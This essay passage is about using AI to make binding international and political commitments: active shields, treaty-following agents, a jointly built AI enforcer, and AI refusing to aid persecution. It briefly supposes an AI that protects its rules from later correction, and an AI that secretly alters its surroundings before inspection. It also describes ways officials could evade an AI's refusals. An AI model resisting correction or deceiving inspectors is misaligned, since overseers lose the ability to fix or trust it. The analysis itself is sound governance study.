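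States could also build the limit into weapons. In 1987 Drexler suggested "active shields", weapons that would work only for defence. Patell and Guest note that the United States already puts locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, though these restrain individuals and not the military as a whole. An active shield would have to detect an attack, and its owner would have a reason to fake one. A weapon that switched itself off over a rival's territory would be harder to fool, because it would only have to detect its own location.

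A related idea is to have a first strike automatically disable some of the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a partly automatic punishment: after a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When European governments used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A punishment carried out by machines would not need other governments' cooperation, but governments also could not stop it if it were triggered by mistake.

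| Means | What it would prevent | Who could check it | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | AI help with the acts it lists | Anyone can read it, but only people with access can test the deployed model | Retrain the model |
| Treaty-following AI | A breach of the treaty by the state's AI agents | Other parties, by testing the agents | Use another ministry's AI, or leave the treaty |
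| Guarded chips | Forbidden training, or moving a model elsewhere | Inspectors, using the chips' records | Tamper with the chips, or use ordinary ones in secret |
| Required proofs | Operations that break a precise rule | Anyone able to run the proof checker | Act outside the system |
| Active shields | A first strike with those weapons | Inspectors with access to the weapons | Fake an attack, or build other weapons |

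### Why a refusal is hard to guarantee

Patell and Guest identify four difficulties with foreclosure guarantees. One is that developers cannot yet reliably steer AI systems' behaviour, and users often get the systems to do things developers trained them to refuse. A promise to a rival is especially hard to protect because the government that owns the system may be the one trying to get around the refusal, and it can try as often as it likes. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of working, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

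*Verification* requires a rival to believe that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no others. Proving that there are no others might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole United States, but the proof would not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, a rival waits as long as it puts the chance of domination at 5% or less. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the United States has a secret system that would be used to dominate it. Inspectors then search and find nothing. If they would have found such a system 90% of the time, the rival's estimate falls to about 4%, so it waits. If they would have found it only 80% of the time, the estimate falls to about 8%, and the rival attacks.

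*Dual-use inventions* could defeat a guarantee even if it worked perfectly on the AI itself. An AI that refused all military work might still invent better ocean sensors for climate research, and a navy could use them to find a rival's missile submarines. Banning all such inventions would give up much of the value of advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie think a state might eventually have to open its entire research system to monitoring to prove that it was not undermining other states' nuclear deterrents.

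AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build one that lacked the guarantee. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the guarantee on, the chance that it had been lost would exceed 5% by the sixth. AI progress is fast enough that six generations would take only a few years. A guarantee that did survive would create a different danger. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, but an AI that protected its rules from every later change would resist good corrections along with bad ones.

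### An enforcer that rivals build together

Each of these devices leaves the promiser in control of the machine that is supposed to bind it. Rivals could instead build the enforcer jointly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China create an impartial military, run by AI systems that must enforce the terms of a deal and are strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. The case for doing this builds on Fearon's account of war and has three premises:

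1. Rivals would both prefer some settlement to a fight.
2. They sometimes fight anyway because nobody can make them keep the settlement.
3. They could jointly build an AI that holds military power and uses it only under agreed rules.

Forethought uses an example to support the claim that rivals prefer a settlement. Two powers have equal chances of a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree to take 5,000 each. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so the even split is far better. This assumes that they care less about each extra unit as they get richer. A ruler who valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly refuse to split. He would accept the split if a struggle destroyed even 1% of the prize, unless he also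 enjoyed his rival's ruin.

States go to war partly because nobody can enforce their agreements, but also because they bluff about their strength. A trusted AI might help with bluffing too, by inspecting both sides' secrets without revealing them to the other side. States have sometimes created an authority above themselves, but the precedents are not very encouraging. The American states gave a federal government the power to tax and raise an army in 1789, and in 1861 several of them went to war to leave it. The members of the European Union kept their armies, and Britain left in 2020. No great power has handed its main weapons to a body it shared with its chief rival.

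The most doubtful premise is that rivals could build such an AI. Forethought suggests that nobody has been able to create a world police force partly because whoever captured it would rule the world. It hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Each country's engineers could watch the training, and each country could hold part of the model so that neither could change it alone. But the engineers would face the same problems with steering and verification as before, and a mistake would now affect an AI with an army. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that even a perfectly transparent AI might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection began.

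Leaders would not have to trust the enforcer completely. A government that saw a 30% chance of ruin without a deal might accept a deal with a 10% chance of ending in ruin. By then, its own armed forces may also rely on AI, which would make a shared system seem less strange than it does now.

Critics can reply that war may come before the enforcer is finished. The prospect of losing everything gives rivals a reason to negotiate, but also to attack before negotiations succeed. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance that they finish the enforcer and a 10% chance that one of them attacks or wins outright. The enforcer then comes first only a third of the time. If faster AI progress doubles both chances, the proportion is still a third. AI therefore improves the odds only if it helps rivals cooperate more than it helps them threaten one another, and nobody knows whether it will.

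A weaker referee might be easier to accept. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests a jointly built AI that would judge whether a promise was sincere but punish nobody. It would probably have to be much more capable than the systems it examined, so it would be expensive to run and have to keep growing. It would also do little about type shift, because a president who sincerely promised to spare his opponents might change his mind or lose the next election.

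Some commenters would go further than creating an enforcer. In the comments on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the same paper, OscarD proposes that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence and each have some influence over its values, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Michael Dickens replies that countries able to cooperate so closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. If they kept to that, neither would need protection from a victorious rival in the meantime.

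### An AI that refuses to persecute

Suppose a new government promises that its AI systems will refuse to help any official persecute members of the former government or the executives of a defeated company. Such refusals would make it harder for officials to search their opponents' pasts for offences, but officials could still use human investigators. The refusals would therefore protect people only to the extent that the state depended on AI.

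The AI would have to tell persecution from lawful prosecution. With access to every case file, it could compare the government's treatment of opponents and allies better than an outsider could. Suppose 40 executives hid similar test results, and 10 of them had backed the losing side. Officials ask for charges against 8 of those 10, but against only 3 of the other 30. If they had chosen at random, the chance of picking so many opponents would be less than one in ten thousand. The AI would have good grounds to refuse until the officials explained the difference.

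The most important cases would seldom provide such numbers. There may be only one former president, or one company that refused a government's terms, as in the Anthropic dispute. Officials who knew about the test could also get around it by giving the AI only their opponents' files, or by splitting the work among many copies so that none could detect the pattern. A shared record of every request would prevent this, but it would also be a list of the government's suspects that someone might steal or misuse.

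Mistakes would be common even if the AI was usually right. If 50 of 1,000 requests to investigate former officials were persecution, an AI that refused 90% of those and 5% of the lawful requests would block 45 cases of persecution and about 48 proper investigations. One of the 48 might be an investigation of a former minister who had ordered a murder. So a refusal should probably send the case to an independent judge rather than end it. But if the government controls the judges, it could still get the approval it wants.

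Narrower rules would be easier to apply. The AI could refuse to search a person's past unless an official named a specific offence and showed some evidence of it. It could also refuse to help with secret detention, or with charges for acts that an amnesty clearly covers. These rules would prevent the open-ended searches that make AI investigators so threatening, though they would not stop every selective prosecution.

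The losers would no longer have the power to check that the promise was being kept. A defeated company's engineers could test the government's model before handing over their own, but the government could buy or train a different one a year later. A treaty would at least give other governments a right to complain. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that AI agents could one day follow human rights treaties, some of which already forbid arbitrary detention. But Maas and Olasunkanmi don't settle when a state should be able to withdraw from a treaty, and a state that wanted to jail its opponents could withdraw first.

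### Binding an unjust settlement

Even a promise that nobody can break may be unfair, because its terms depend on how strong each side was when they agreed. In Forethought's example, a power with an even chance of winning would reject anything less than 100 of the 10,000 units. If its chance fell to 10%, it would accept about 2.5 units. An even split is possible only while both sides' chances are between roughly 8% and 92%. This is a reason to negotiate early, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. But people who negotiate early know less about what they are giving away.

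Some people who have to live under the deal may have no part in making it. For example, two presidents could instruct a shared enforcer to protect them both from their own voters. Human judges eventually set aside Peru's amnesty and got around Chile's. But Chile's judges might have had nobody to carry out their orders if the country's police and prosecutors had relied on an AI that could only follow the generals' reading of the law.

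The ability to make binding promises can also invite threats. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries could pressure the United States into commitments much less reasonable than respecting their sovereignty. An AI executive who still controlled a dangerous system could similarly demand permanent immunity for anything he might do in future. Today a government could truthfully reply that it cannot bind its successors, but it could not say so if it had a perfect enforcer.

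Forethought suggests several ways to keep a bad deal from lasting forever:

- *Renegotiation at set dates.* The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources were worth.
- *A clause that voids the deal.* The parties could agree to cancel it if a future AI model that they both accept finds that they seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could have known at the time.
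- *A cap.* A deal between individuals might cover no more than, say, 10% of each person's claim on future resources, so that nobody could sign away everything.

Each of these also makes the promise less reassuring. If both sides know a deal will expire, they may race to be stronger when it does, and the weaker side may again prefer to fight while it can. An executive would gain little from immunity that a future AI could cancel. Renegotiation can still work when the stakes are lower. Intelsat, an American-led satellite network, began in 1964 under interim agreements, and in 1973 its members replaced them with permanent ones that reduced American control.

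A promise not to punish the losers could avoid much of this conflict if it protected people without preserving their power. Chile, for example, could have promised not to punish Pinochet in retirement without having any unelected senators. Immunity for past acts could be lifelong, since it would still end when the people it covers die. Reserved seats, vetoes and control over AI systems could expire much sooner.
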